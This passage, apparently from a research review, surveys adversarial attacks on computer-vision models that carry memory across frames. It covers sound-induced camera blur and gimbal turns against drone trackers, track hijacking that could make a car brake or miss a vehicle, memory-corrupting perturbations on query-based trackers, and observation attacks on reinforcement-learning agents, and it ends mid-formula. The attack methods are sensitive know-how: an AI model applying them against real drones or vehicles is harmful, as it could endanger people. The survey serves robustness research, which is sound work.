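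The tracker scores each place in the picture and locates the object where the score is highest. The attack finds the highest-scoring background location and adjusts $W$ and $A$ to move the peak there. A slow version takes ten gradient steps and alters every fifth frame. A fast version uses a trained network to choose $W$ and $A$ for every frame in one pass, with an extra penalty that keeps its light values close to equal. The fast version still needs about 43 milliseconds a frame, longer than the 33 available at 30 frames a second.

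The main target was SiamRPN++, which compares each frame with a template of the object. Without blur, its precision on OTB100, a standard collection of tracking videos, was 87.8, meaning it placed the object's centre close to the true centre in about 88% of frames. The table shows how many points it lost.

| Blur | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack changes the pace only | 20.2 | 7.0 |
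| Attack changes the light only | 34.4 | 29.5 |
| Attack changes both | 41.7 | 32.5 |

Ordinary blur lowered the tracker's score by only 1.6 points, although ordinary changes between neighbouring frames cause many image classifiers to err. Most of the attack's strength came from the uneven light values, which an ordinary shutter doesn't produce. The drops of 7.0 and 20.2 points therefore better indicate what movement alone could do. Even these may be too high, because the attack let neighbouring pixels move at different speeds.

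With a lighter image network, MobileNetv2, the same tracker lost 49.6 points to the slow version and 37.3 to the fast one. On a set of drone videos, the slow version lowered the tracker's score by 30.4 points with the larger network and 34.7 with the lighter one.

The slow version's results also suggest that errors lasted beyond the blurred frames. If the attack altered one frame in five and the tracker recovered at once, precision could fall by at most about 20 points, even if the tracker missed the object in every altered frame, but it fell by 41.7 points. The reported running times are consistent with the attack leaving the other four frames clean. SiamRPN++ has no recurrent state, but it searches each frame around the place where it last found the object. After one wrong answer, it may search in the wrong place, so the stored position can carry an attack's effect into later frames.

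Guo and colleagues tested one tracker with a recurrent part, KYS, which Bhat, Danelljan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Know Your Surroundings*. KYS keeps a state for every region of the picture around the object, which can record, for example, that a region contains a similar-looking object to avoid. A convolutional GRU updates the states after every frame. The tests on KYS used only transfer attacks, with blur computed on SiamRPN++ and its larger network:

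| Tracker | Information from earlier frames | Precision without attack | Lost to slow version | Lost to fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ with MobileNetv2 | First-frame template and last position | 86.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| DiMP50 | Stored features from past frames | 89.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| DiMP18 | Stored features from past frames | 87.1 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| KYS | Recurrent state for each region | 89.5 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

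The tracker most similar to the attacked one lost the least performance, although perturbations usually transfer best between similar models. The trackers that keep more information from past frames lost more. Blurred frames may have corrupted what they stored. KYS, for example, feeds its final scores back into the GRU, so an error in one frame can enter the state and affect the next frame. But the trackers also differ in many other ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of the stored information.

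KYS lost 1.3 and 1.6 points more than DiMP50. These differences are too small to show that recurrence made KYS weaker, and the results give no sign that it helped. A white-box attack on KYS could have searched for blur that corrupts its recurrent state, but Guo and colleagues do not report one. Blur attacks have also targeted trackers that pass object queries from frame to frame, but those trackers organise their memory by object.

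### Shaking the camera with sound

Sound can cause real blur without anyone editing the picture. Many cameras have a stabiliser that measures the camera's movement and compensates for it. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) identified this as a weak point. They explain that sound can make the motion sensor give false readings, so the stabiliser compensates for a movement that never happened and blurs the image even if the camera is still.

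Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *TPatch*, combined this kind of blur with a printed patch. The patch is harmless in a sharp picture but causes a mistake when a particular blur falls on it. They modelled the blur as an average of shifted pictures and trained the patch with two goals at once. The detector had to make the desired mistake with the blur and give the normal answer without it. In simulation, an attack counted as successful only if both happened:

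| Attack | Targets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | Three detectors | 88.4% |
| Make the detector report an object that isn't there | Three detectors | 91.9% |
| Change an image's label | Eight classifiers | 85.7% |

The blur had to match the intended strength and direction. For one patch, the attack worked up to 97% of the time when the blur had the intended strength and direction, but never when its angle was far off. At half the intended strength, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. Simulated blur from ordinary driving never activated the patch in 500 images.

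In road tests, Zhu and colleagues reported the best run of 150 consecutive frames, in which the attack hid a sign in 100% of frames and created a false one in 86.4%. An average over the whole drive would make the attack look less reliable. Still, if blur activates the patch for 150 frames, or five seconds at 30 frames a second, a recurrent model would need to remember much more than a moment of clear video to resist the attack. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues tested only CNN detectors and classifiers.

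Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, tried lower-pitched sound on a webcam without a stabiliser. The sound vibrated the camera directly while it filmed 100 still photographs on a monitor. They then ran the object detector YOLO11 on each frame. In the two most damaging pitch ranges, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and sometimes reported objects that weren't there.

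These effects are much smaller than those of the earlier attack, which Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues say succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The false stabiliser movements may explain part of the difference, because a stabiliser can turn a small vibration into a large shift. Their measure of success also matters, because their detection rate is the share of reported detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that YOLO11 misses completely isn't counted, while a confident false detection raises the rate. The true loss of accuracy could therefore be larger than 10%.

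YOLO11 processed every frame separately, so the study doesn't show whether memory would have helped. The same setup would suit a test of memory, since the photographs don't move and the correct answer stays the same for the whole recording.

### Turning the camera until the tracker follows the wrong object

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses displacement instead of blur. Drones that follow a person often carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. Sound again causes false sensor readings, and the gimbal turns the camera to compensate. The attacker keeps adjusting the sound so that the turns add up in one direction.

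When the camera turns, everything in the picture shifts together. Suppose two people, each 40 pixels wide, stand 60 pixels apart, and the tracker is following the one on the left. If the picture suddenly shifts 60 pixels to the left, the person on the right lands exactly where the target was. A tracker that expects little movement will choose the wrong person, because that person's box now has an intersection over union of 1 with the target's previous box, while the target's own box has 0.

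Without access to the drone's video, the attack program measures the positions of the drone and the two people, calculates what the camera should be recording, and runs its own tracker on the result. It then plans the turn most likely to bring the tracker's box onto the wrong person. Li and colleagues simulated two gimbals and five trackers, with 108 trials for each combination. Each cell gives the results for the two gimbals.

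| Tracker | Method | Followed the wrong object | Followed the wrong object or lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCF | Appearance near the last position | 70.3%, 72.2% | 94.4%, 87.5% |
| SiamRPN | Learned appearance near the last position | 83.3%, 90.2% | 88.9%, 93.1% |
| DaSiamRPN | As SiamRPN, with training to reject similar objects | 92.6%, 97.2% | 98.1%, 100% |
| SORT | Predicted position and box overlap | 59.3%, 55.6% | 94.4%, 96.3% |
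| UCMCTrack | Predicted position with camera-motion compensation | 68.5%, 61.1% | 92.6%, 87.0% |

Without an attack, SORT followed the wrong object in 11.1% of trials and failed in 24% overall, while the other trackers did not fail. Strong wind raised SORT's total failures to 75%, but it never made SORT settle on the wrong object. The attack's result therefore depended on its planned direction, not only on shaking. Blur had little effect because the gimbals turned too slowly to cause much.

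Li and colleagues write that compensating for camera motion can lower the attack's success, though not enough to stop it. Their simulations support this only if losing the target counts as a success for the attack. UCMCTrack, which compensates for camera motion, failed less often overall than SORT, by 1.8 points on one gimbal and 9.3 on the other. But it followed the wrong object more often, by 9.2 and 5.5 points. Since results varied by several points between repeated runs, neither difference is certain. In physical bench tests, with ten trials per tracker in each of two set-ups, the attack made both trackers fail every time. SORT followed the wrong person in six of ten trials in each set-up, and UCMCTrack did so in eight trials in the first and all ten in the second.

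Compensation may therefore help a tracker keep following an object without ensuring that it is the right one. That could be worse for a drone's operator than losing the target, because the tracker's confidence stayed about the same after it switched to the wrong object.

Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames a second made the attack less successful, especially against trackers that rely on appearance. As the displacement example shows, the same camera turn moves objects half as far between frames at the higher rate, so the boxes overlap more and the target is more likely to stay in the search area.

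Over all 110 physical trials, the tracker followed the wrong person in 79.1% and failed in 95.5%. Ten of these trials were on a commercial drone in flight, and its built-in tracker followed the wrong person six times and lost the target twice. The sound source was attached to the gimbal or a few centimetres away, so the physical tests do not show that the attack works from a distance.

None of the five named trackers has a learned recurrent state, but SORT has a simple recurrent memory, an estimate of each object's position and velocity that it carries from frame to frame and corrects with every detection. SORT was the least likely to follow the wrong object, and the attack took longer to work on it than on SiamRPN. But it often lost the target instead, so remembering velocity did little to lower its total failure rate, which was about as high as the others'.

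### When memory should help and when it should not

None of these studies compared a CNN+LSTM with a 3D CNN or a single-frame CNN under adversarial blur, so any claim about how memory would affect a classifier under such blur is an inference from how the models work.

Memory should help when a blur is short and follows clear frames. The table shows how much of the state still comes from clear frames at the end of a blur that follows a long stretch of clear video. It compares the leaky memory from the 40-frame example with a model that averages the last 16 frames.

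| Blurred frames in a row | Memory at 0.9 | Memory at 0.99 | Average of last 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 81% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 38% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 0% |

A plain average over 16 frames tolerates a short blur slightly better than a memory with a retention of 0.9. After a second of blur at 30 frames a second, neither has much clear video left. Only the long memory does, but it takes longer to lose the blurred content once the picture clears. The percentages describe how much clear information remains, not accuracy, since one misleading frame can affect the output more than several clear ones.

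A gated model could do better if it learned from blurred training videos to keep its update gate almost closed during a blur. But an attacker who has the model's weights could search for a blur that opens the gate.

The benefit also depends on whether the stored information is still true. A person who was juggling before a short blur is probably still juggling during it, so an action classifier can rely on its earlier answer. An object's position goes out of date much faster. An object moving at 1,000 pixels a second travels 100 pixels in three frames. If it slows to 800 pixels a second as the blur begins, a tracker that still uses the old velocity will be 20 pixels off after three frames. For a box 40 pixels wide, that gives an intersection over union of 0.33.

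A large jump can make the memory misleading even if every frame is sharp. KYS has to match each region of the new frame with a region of the old one before it can use its stored states:

$$\hat{h}^{\,r} = \sum_{r'} p(r' \mid r)\, h^{r'}$$

Here $h^{r'}$ is the old state of region $r'$, and $p(r' \mid r)$ is the estimated probability that region $r$ in the new frame came from $r'$. To save computation, KYS considers only displacements up to a fixed maximum. If a camera turn shifts the target further than that between two frames, the target's old region isn't among the candidates, so the target can't receive its own state.

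Bhat and colleagues gave KYS two safeguards that might limit the damage. KYS calculates how certain each match is, so it can give less weight to a state when many regions seem equally likely. It also rejects any location where the object's appearance scores too low, regardless of the state. Either safeguard could fail if a similar-looking object landed within range, because KYS could calculate a high certainty for the match and the object could score well on appearance. Li and colleagues did not test KYS, but they found that trackers that rely on appearance followed the wrong object more often when the two objects looked identical.

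A detector that processes each frame separately avoids this problem, since it has no earlier position to match. It can still find both people after the camera turns, but it can't identify which one was the target.

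## Detectors and trackers that carry memory between frames

Earlier frames can help a detector find an object that is blurred or hidden in the current one, but they don't necessarily protect the detector from attack. Pavlitskaya and colleagues fooled a detector by altering only part of its four-frame input. Their results show which frames matter most and how much adversarial training helps.

### A detector with a four-frame window

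The attacked network, which has no hidden state, takes four images half a second apart and predicts bounding boxes for the last one. A separate 2D CNN processes each image, and 3D convolutions then combine the four sets of features.

Both attacks were white-box and universal. One added faint noise to the whole picture, and the other added a visible patch of 71 by 71 pixels, about 1% of the picture. Pavlitskaya and colleagues first designed the noise to maximise the detector's error, but this mostly produced false objects. When they instead aimed for the output that an empty scene would give, the noise made real objects disappear.

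The experiments used two driving-image datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The table gives the average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or reports false ones. The noise limits are on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Patch | Noise, 5 levels | Noise, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Ordinary | 74.82 | 13.62 | 34.73 | 2.08 |
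| | Adversarial, with patches | 66.47 | 52.18 | 24.46 | 23.07 |
| | Adversarial, with noise of 5 levels | 62.77 | 42.82 | 61.52 | 61.75 |
| nuScenes | Ordinary | 73.20 | 6.20 | 9.03 | 0.15 |
| | Adversarial, with patches | 74.04 | 61.89 | 27.71 | 27.65 |
| | Adversarial, with noise of 5 levels | 72.24 | 3.51 | 71.85 | 68.19 |

The ordinary detector was vulnerable even with four frames of history. Adversarial training worked well against the kind of perturbation used in training, whether noise or a patch, but not reliably against the other kind. On nuScenes, the detector trained on noise did worse against the patch than the ordinary one. Adversarial training took five times as long as usual, and a faster version that computes each perturbation in a single step failed completely. The adversarially trained detectors also remained vulnerable to perturbations computed for one particular sequence.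 In the example Pavlitskaya and colleagues show, such noise removed every detection.

They also attacked only some of the four images in the window, using noise of 10 levels on KITTI. Altering only the oldest image did the least damage, leaving the average precision at 58.46. The strongest of these partial attacks lowered it to 2.74, almost as far as the attack on all four images. The images just before the current one mattered most, and altering only the current image was much less effective than altering earlier images too.

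Clean history therefore helps against an attacker who can alter only the newest image. In a running system, however, that image becomes part of the history half a second later. If the detector makes a prediction for every new image, one altered image can affect four predictions in a row.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not attack a single-frame detector, so their results can't show whether four frames are safer than one. They did train detectors with shorter windows, and average precision on nuScenes without an attack was 73.20 with four images, 63.12 with three and 52.18 with two. They concluded that a longer history also improves robustness, but they published no scores under attack for the shorter windows. They also wrote that the attack became weaker as the window shrank, which, if anything, is evidence against that conclusion.

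### The same detector with and without its past

Bird's-eye-view detectors allow a more direct comparison. They combine images from several cameras on a car into a map of the surroundings seen from above, then find objects in the map. Some exist in two versions, one that uses only the current images and one that also uses information from earlier frames. BEVFormer, for example, carries its map from one frame into the next, which makes it recurrent.

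*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) compared two such pairs under patch attacks. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, where higher is better. The score combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and size.

| Detector | Uses past frames | One patch per object category | One patch shared across time |
|---|---|---|---|
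| BEVDet | No | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| BEVDet4D | Yes | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| BEVFormer, static version | No | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 35.9 | 35.0 |

The version with past frames scored higher in all four comparisons. Some of this advantage may reflect better accuracy before the attack, since a detector that starts with a higher score can lose as much as the other and still score higher.

*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) compared how much performance a small BEVFormer lost under attack with and without temporal information. The attack optimised a perturbation on the first frame of each scene, applied it to the next 19 frames, and then repeated the process for the second half of the scene. The detector lost notably less performance when it used temporal information.

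*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports the opposite result, also for BEVFormer. When the attacker altered every frame as it arrived, a larger BEVFormer scored lower with its memory than without it. The study also measured how far the attack shifted the features in the detector's map. Under the continuous attack, this feature error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When the attacker altered only the eleventh frame, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.22 under the continuous attack.

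These measurements support both effects. Clean history reduced the error from a single altered frame, while altered history increased it. The error levelled off within a few frames, as it would under a constant change in the leaky memory of the 40-frame example.

The rankings may differ because the attackers computed their perturbations differently. A patch shared across time has to work at every moment, and a perturbation reused for 19 frames fits most of them poorly, a problem that computing a new one for each frame avoids. This explanation is untested, because the studies also used different model sizes and kinds of perturbation.

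An attacker can also account for the detector's memory. *AdvMTO* (2026) designs the appearance of an object placed in the scene so that the detector misses a target. For each test moment, the attack rebuilds the detector's memory from the start of the scene with the object in view, then computes gradients through the current frame and every earlier memory update. A detector that resists patches designed without considering its memory may still fail against such an object.

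### A recurrent detector for event cameras

Fast motion is the main reason for using event cameras. An event camera reports each change in brightness at each pixel within microseconds, instead of taking whole pictures at intervals. The Recurrent Vision Transformer (RVT), a detector for these cameras, is recurrent in the sense used here. According to *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection* (2026), LSTMs in each of its four stages start from the state of the previous time step.

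Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, designed clothing that hides its wearer from RVT. They put a pattern of black and white squares on a 3D model of a moving person, simulated the events an event camera would record, and improved the pattern using gradients computed through the whole process. The attack depends on movement because the camera reports only changes in brightness, and a person standing perfectly still in steady light causes almost no events regardless of what they wear.

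In simulation, at a 25% confidence threshold, RVT missed the person wearing the adversarial pattern in 63.1% of sequences. When the clothing was plain white, plain black or randomly patterned, it missed the person in 1.2% to 4.7% of sequences. The adversarial pattern hid the person in 21.9% of sequences when it was only on the legs, compared with 4.7% for the upper body and 1.2% for the arms.

Lin and colleagues then made clothes from paper printed with the pattern. Indoors, RVT missed the wearer in 74.3% of sequences, compared with 4.3% and 0% for two sets of ordinary clothes. Outdoors the rate was 46.0%, but there was no comparison with ordinary clothes. The rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. At 1%, RVT missed the wearer in only 2.1% of sequences indoors. Those low-confidence detections were of little use, though, because average precision indoors was 0% at every threshold.

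In these recordings, RVT's average precision indoors was only between 9.1% and 19.2% even for people in ordinary clothes, perhaps because it was trained on a driving dataset. A detector better suited to the scene might be harder to fool.

The attack shows that a recurrent detector built for fast motion can fail against a wearable pattern. It doesn't show that recurrence caused the failure, because Lin and colleagues tested no detector without memory. The person also wore the pattern at every time step, so RVT had no clean view of them to preserve in its state.

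### Hijacking a tracker's estimate of motion

In driving systems, a tracker usually connects the detector's boxes into paths and is designed to tolerate brief errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two common rules. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ frames, and it deletes a track only after $R$ frames without a matching detection. At 30 frames a second, the recommended values are $H = 6$ and $R = 60$. An attack that only hides a car from the detector must therefore succeed for about two seconds without a break to erase the car from the tracker's output.

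Jia and colleagues found a much quicker way through the tracker's memory. Like SORT, the tracker they attacked estimates each object's position $x$ and velocity $v$. It uses a Kalman filter, which corrects each prediction with the new detection $z$. In simplified form,

$$\hat{x}_t = x_{t-1} + v_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = \hat{x}_t + k(z_t - \hat{x}_t), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + g(z_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

where $k$ and $g$ set how strongly the detection corrects the position and the velocity. The attacker places an adversarial patch on the object. The patch hides the object's true box from the detector and creates a false one slightly to the side, still close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same object.

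Suppose a car's box is 60 pixels wide and stays at position 0. Let $k$ be 0.8 and $g$ be 0.5, and let the tracker accept a match if the intersection over union is at least 0.3.

1. In the first attacked frame, the false box is at 20. The tracker accepts it, moves its estimate to 16 and sets the velocity to 10 pixels per frame.
2. The tracker now predicts position 26. If the attack stopped here, the true box at 0 would still overlap enough to match (0.40), and the tracker could recover.
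3. The attacker instead hides the car for one more frame. The tracker has nothing to correct its prediction, so the estimate moves to 26.
4. In the next frame, it predicts position 36. The true box is visible again, but the overlap is only 0.25, and the tracker treats the car as a new object.

Two errors remain after the attack ends. The old track keeps moving in the false direction for up to 60 frames, and the real car is missing from the output until the tracker has detected it six times. Jia and colleagues describe how this could cause a crash. A parked car could appear to move into the road, causing an emergency stop, or the car ahead could appear to leave the lane and vanish for a fifth of a second.

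Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving clips with the detector YOLOv3. It needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three it succeeded nearly every time. With only one altered frame, it succeeded in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how heavily the filter weighted new detections. An attack that only hid the object succeeded on at most about 25% of clips unless it lasted for all $R$ frames. The rates on the road could be lower, because Jia and colleagues picked the clips by hand to suit the two scenarios and altered recorded video rather than real cars.

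### How trackers pass queries from frame to frame

Newer trackers do detection and matching in one network. The query vector they carry for each tracked object stores what the network has learned about the object's appearance and movement. For each frame, such a tracker works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the frame into a map of features.
2. The tracker takes the track queries from the previous frame and adds a set of detection queries, which look for new objects.
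3. A transformer compares all the queries with one another and with the image. This lets it suppress duplicates, for example when a track query and a detection query have found the same person.
4. For each query, the network outputs a box and a confidence score.
5. An update module turns the queries of active tracks into the track queries for the next frame.

An object keeps its identity as long as its query keeps finding it. The tracker needs no separate matching step, but each query depends on its own earlier values, as a hidden state does. Some of these trackers also have a longer-term memory $M$, which the module updates together with the track queries $Q$:

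$$(Q_t, M_t) = \mathrm{Update}(Q_t^{\mathrm{out}}, M_{t-1})$$

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two attacks on this carried state. The first, query flooding, exploits the limit on how many tracks the tracker can carry. If the tracker has room for 100 tracks and is following 90 people, 30 convincing false tracks will push out 20 real ones. The attack raises the confidence of unused queries, makes them look like good matches for real objects, and makes their states resemble those of real tracks in the previous frame. Without this resemblance, the tracker may drop the false tracks after one frame.

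The second attack, memory corruption, adds no false objects. It looks for a perturbation that minimises

$$\lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_i^t, h_i^{t-1})\big] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_i^t \rVert^2\big]$$

where $h_i^t$ is the state of tracked object $i$ at frame $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tracks. The first term makes each object's state point in a different direction from its state one frame earlier, so the tracker no longer connects the two. The second shrinks the state towards zero. The first does most of the work. When Bouzidi and colleagues left it out, the attack lost between 10 and 14 points of its effect on the three trackers they checked.

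### What corrupting the carried state achieved

Bouzidi and colleagues attacked five trackers. MOTR, MOTRv2 and CO-MOT carry only queries between frames, MeMOTR adds a long-term memory, and Samba uses a state-space model. The test videos came from MOT17, with about 21 people per frame, and MOT20, with about 150. The attacker had full access to the weights and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the HOTA score, which combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it maintains their identities. It also shows the strongest of three earlier attacks, one of which was Jia and colleagues' hijacking.

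| Tracker | Videos | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | MOT17 | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| | MOT20 | 55.1 | 41.4 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | MOT17 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 |
| | MOT20 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| CO-MOT | MOT17 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 |
| | MOT20 | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 49.3 |
| MeMOTR | MOT17 | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
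| | MOT20 | 69.6 | 44.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | MOT17 | 62.9 | 52.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| | MOT20 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 54.9 |

Bouzidi and colleagues concluded that attacks designed for older trackers don't work well on trackers that carry memory. Their results support this for hijacking against MOTRv2, which lowered the tracker's MOT20 score by only 1.3 points. But Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes, harmed MOTRv2 about as much as the best new attack. The new attacks were more than three points stronger than every earlier one in only three of the ten cases, all on MeMOTR or Samba. Targeting the carried state therefore helped most against the two trackers with the most elaborate memory.

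The limit on the number of tracks explains only part of the results. If it were the main weakness, flooding should do more harm in crowds, where fewer tracks are free. It did for MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, but MeMOTR lost 26 points on MOT17 and only 12 on the much more crowded MOT20.

Memory corruption mainly affected identities. On MOT20, it raised MeMOTR's rate of identity switches from 0.46 to 4.90. Simulated blur had a similar effect. Bouzidi and colleagues modelled the blur that sound can cause in a stabilised camera, tuned its direction and strength to corrupt the memory, and kept each blur for three frames. HOTA fell by 5 to 19 points, depending on the tracker and the dataset. For MOTR on MOT20, the identity part of the score fell from 75.9 to 39.7, while the detection part fell only from 40.6 to 34.1. They did not test untuned blur of the same strength, so some of this loss may come from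 blur in general. They also did not try the attack on a real camera.

The attacks were less effective without access to the target tracker's weights. In a separate test with three altered frames, perturbations computed on MeMOTR cut its score on MOT17 from 67.4 to 46.0 with memory corruption and to 29.1 with flooding. Perturbations computed on the other four trackers left the score between 55.2 and 60.7. Those computed on Samba were the most effective, which suggests that a substitute model with a similar memory helps the attacker.

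The scores don't show how long the damage from one altered frame lasts, because the attack was probably repeated throughout each video. Each digital perturbation lasted one frame, and a single bad frame could hardly lower the score of an MOT17 video, which runs for hundreds of frames, by 20 points. The evidence on duration comes from individual examples. In one, a single altered frame made MeMOTR drop every track. Although the following frames were clean, the tracker had recovered no tracks ten frames later and began to create new ones only after 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second. In another, MOTR had still not recovered the original identities 15 frames after a blurred frame.

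Bouzidi and colleagues argue that trackers that detect first and match afterwards would recover sooner, because they match objects anew in every frame. However, they did not attack any tracker of this kind. Jia and colleagues' results are evidence against such a clear distinction, because the Kalman filter in their tracker also carried a false velocity forward, and the false track could last up to 60 frames.

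### How hard the first error is to cause and how long it lasts

At the recommended settings, this tracker's memory makes the first error harder to cause only if the attacker ignores the memory, and it can make errors last longer. If a detector works alone, an attacker who fools it for three frames gets three frames of wrong output. The tracker can usually follow the object through those frames, so the same attack fails on at least three clips in four. But if the attacker uses the three frames to hijack the track, the attack almost always succeeds, and the error can last 20 times as long as the attack.

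Whether the effect of an altered image has a time limit depends on the kind of memory. The four-frame detector that Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested is no longer affected by an altered image after four predictions. *See No Evil* (2025) attacks a tracker that stores a fixed number of past states for each object, and explains that corrupted states influence its decisions until they drop out of this history. Some of the error may remain even then, because the tracker used the corrupted states to compute newer ones. A tracker that instead updates a query at every frame has no fixed point at which an old error must disappear.

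A tracker can also recover location and identity at different times. Once MeMOTR creates new tracks, it can locate people again but cannot identify which of them it was following before. That may be enough for a car that has to avoid everyone, but a drone that has to follow one person also needs to recover that person's identity.

Jia and colleagues also tested a tracker that deletes a track after 5 frames without a match instead of 60. With this shorter memory, a hijacked track would last at most a sixth of a second, but an attacker could erase an object by hiding it from the detector for 5 frames. Hijacking still took only two to three frames on average.

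## Agents that act on attacked observations: when memory helps

A drone that turns the wrong way changes what its camera records next, whereas a classifier's mistake has no effect on later frames of a video. Researchers study systems like the drone with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, while a recurrent policy also uses a hidden state.

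The strongest theoretical case for memory comes from this field. Once an adversary alters what an agent observes, the agent can no longer determine the true state of the world from its current observation alone, but its earlier observations and actions may help.

### A robot with an unreliable room sensor

Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability. At each of ten steps, it reads a sensor that reports which room it is in, then stays or moves to the other room. The sensor is wrong 30% of the time, at random, but the robot's moves always succeed. It earns one point for each step it ends in room B.

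Without memory, the best the robot can do is move when the reading is A and stay when the reading is B. It ends up in B 70% of the time and earns 7 points on average.

With memory, the robot can check its readings against one another. Suppose it reads A and moves, reads B and stays, and then reads A. If the first reading was right, the move took the robot to B. The second reading also places it in B, and only the third places it in A. The probability that it is in B is

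$$\frac{0.7^2 \times 0.3}{0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.3^2 \times 0.7} = 0.7$$

Here the memoryless robot would move and lose the point 70% of the time, while the robot with memory stays. If the robot with memory always chooses the room that most of its readings support, and breaks ties with its latest reading, it is right 78% of the time by the third step and 90% by the ninth. Over ten steps it earns 8.2 points on average.

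Suppose an attacker knows this rule and can choose which three of the ten readings to falsify. Falsifying the last three achieves nothing, because the seven correct readings before them outweigh them. If the attacker falsifies the first three instead, the robot loses five points, because the correct readings don't catch up until the sixth step.

| False readings | Points without memory | Points with memory |
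|---|---|---|
| 30% of readings, at random | 7 | 8.2 |
| The last three | 7 | 10 |
| The first three | 7 | 5 |
| 50% of readings, at random | 5 | 5 |

The robot could give early readings less weight, but an attacker who knew this could attack later steps instead. If half of all readings are false at random, they carry no information, and no policy can average more than 5 points.

### What the theory guarantees

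Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the problem in general form. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with a similar state $\nu(s_t)$. The agent acts on the false state, but the world continues from the true one:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

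Here $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the action and $p$ describes how the world responds. In a three-state example, the policy that is best without an attack gets no reward under attack, because the adversary makes it choose the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random gets some reward, because the false observations can't influence it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

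In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) held either the agent or the adversary fixed at a time. With a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable decision problem, in which observations reveal only part of the true state. The best policies for such problems typically depend on history. Russo and Proutiere (2019) had already made this argument for recurrent policies in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

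Zhang and colleagues described an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. An adversary could shift the agent's reported position by one square, which was enough to send a memoryless agent into a trap repeatedly. The agent used no neural network, so the failure came from the policy rather than a network's sensitivity to small changes. A standard solver then found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the maximum reward. However, the adversary had been trained against the memoryless agent and didn't adapt to the new policy.

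If the policy is fixed instead, the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem. Its "action" is the false state $\hat{s}$, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the true state changes according to

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The attacker can then use reinforcement learning to find a strong attack. This also works against a recurrent agent if the attacker treats the agent's hidden state as part of the state of the world.

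*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed memoryless policy in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. But when the attacker can alter observations, computing the best defence is NP-hard, even approximately, so no efficient general method is known.

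A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is at least as good as the best memoryless one, even against an attacker who adapts. But training may not find that policy. The robot with memory uses a rule that assumes errors are random, so it does worse than the memoryless one when the first three readings are false.

### Training against a learned adversary

Russo and Proutiere trained attacks by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and playing the video game Pong. They report that recurrent policies resisted better than memoryless ones. They also found that smooth policies, whose actions change little when the observation changes slightly, are harder to attack. They proved a limit on the damage:

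$$\lVert V^{\pi} - V^{\pi\circ\chi} \rVert_\infty \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(R + \gamma \lVert V^{\pi} \rVert_\infty\right)$$

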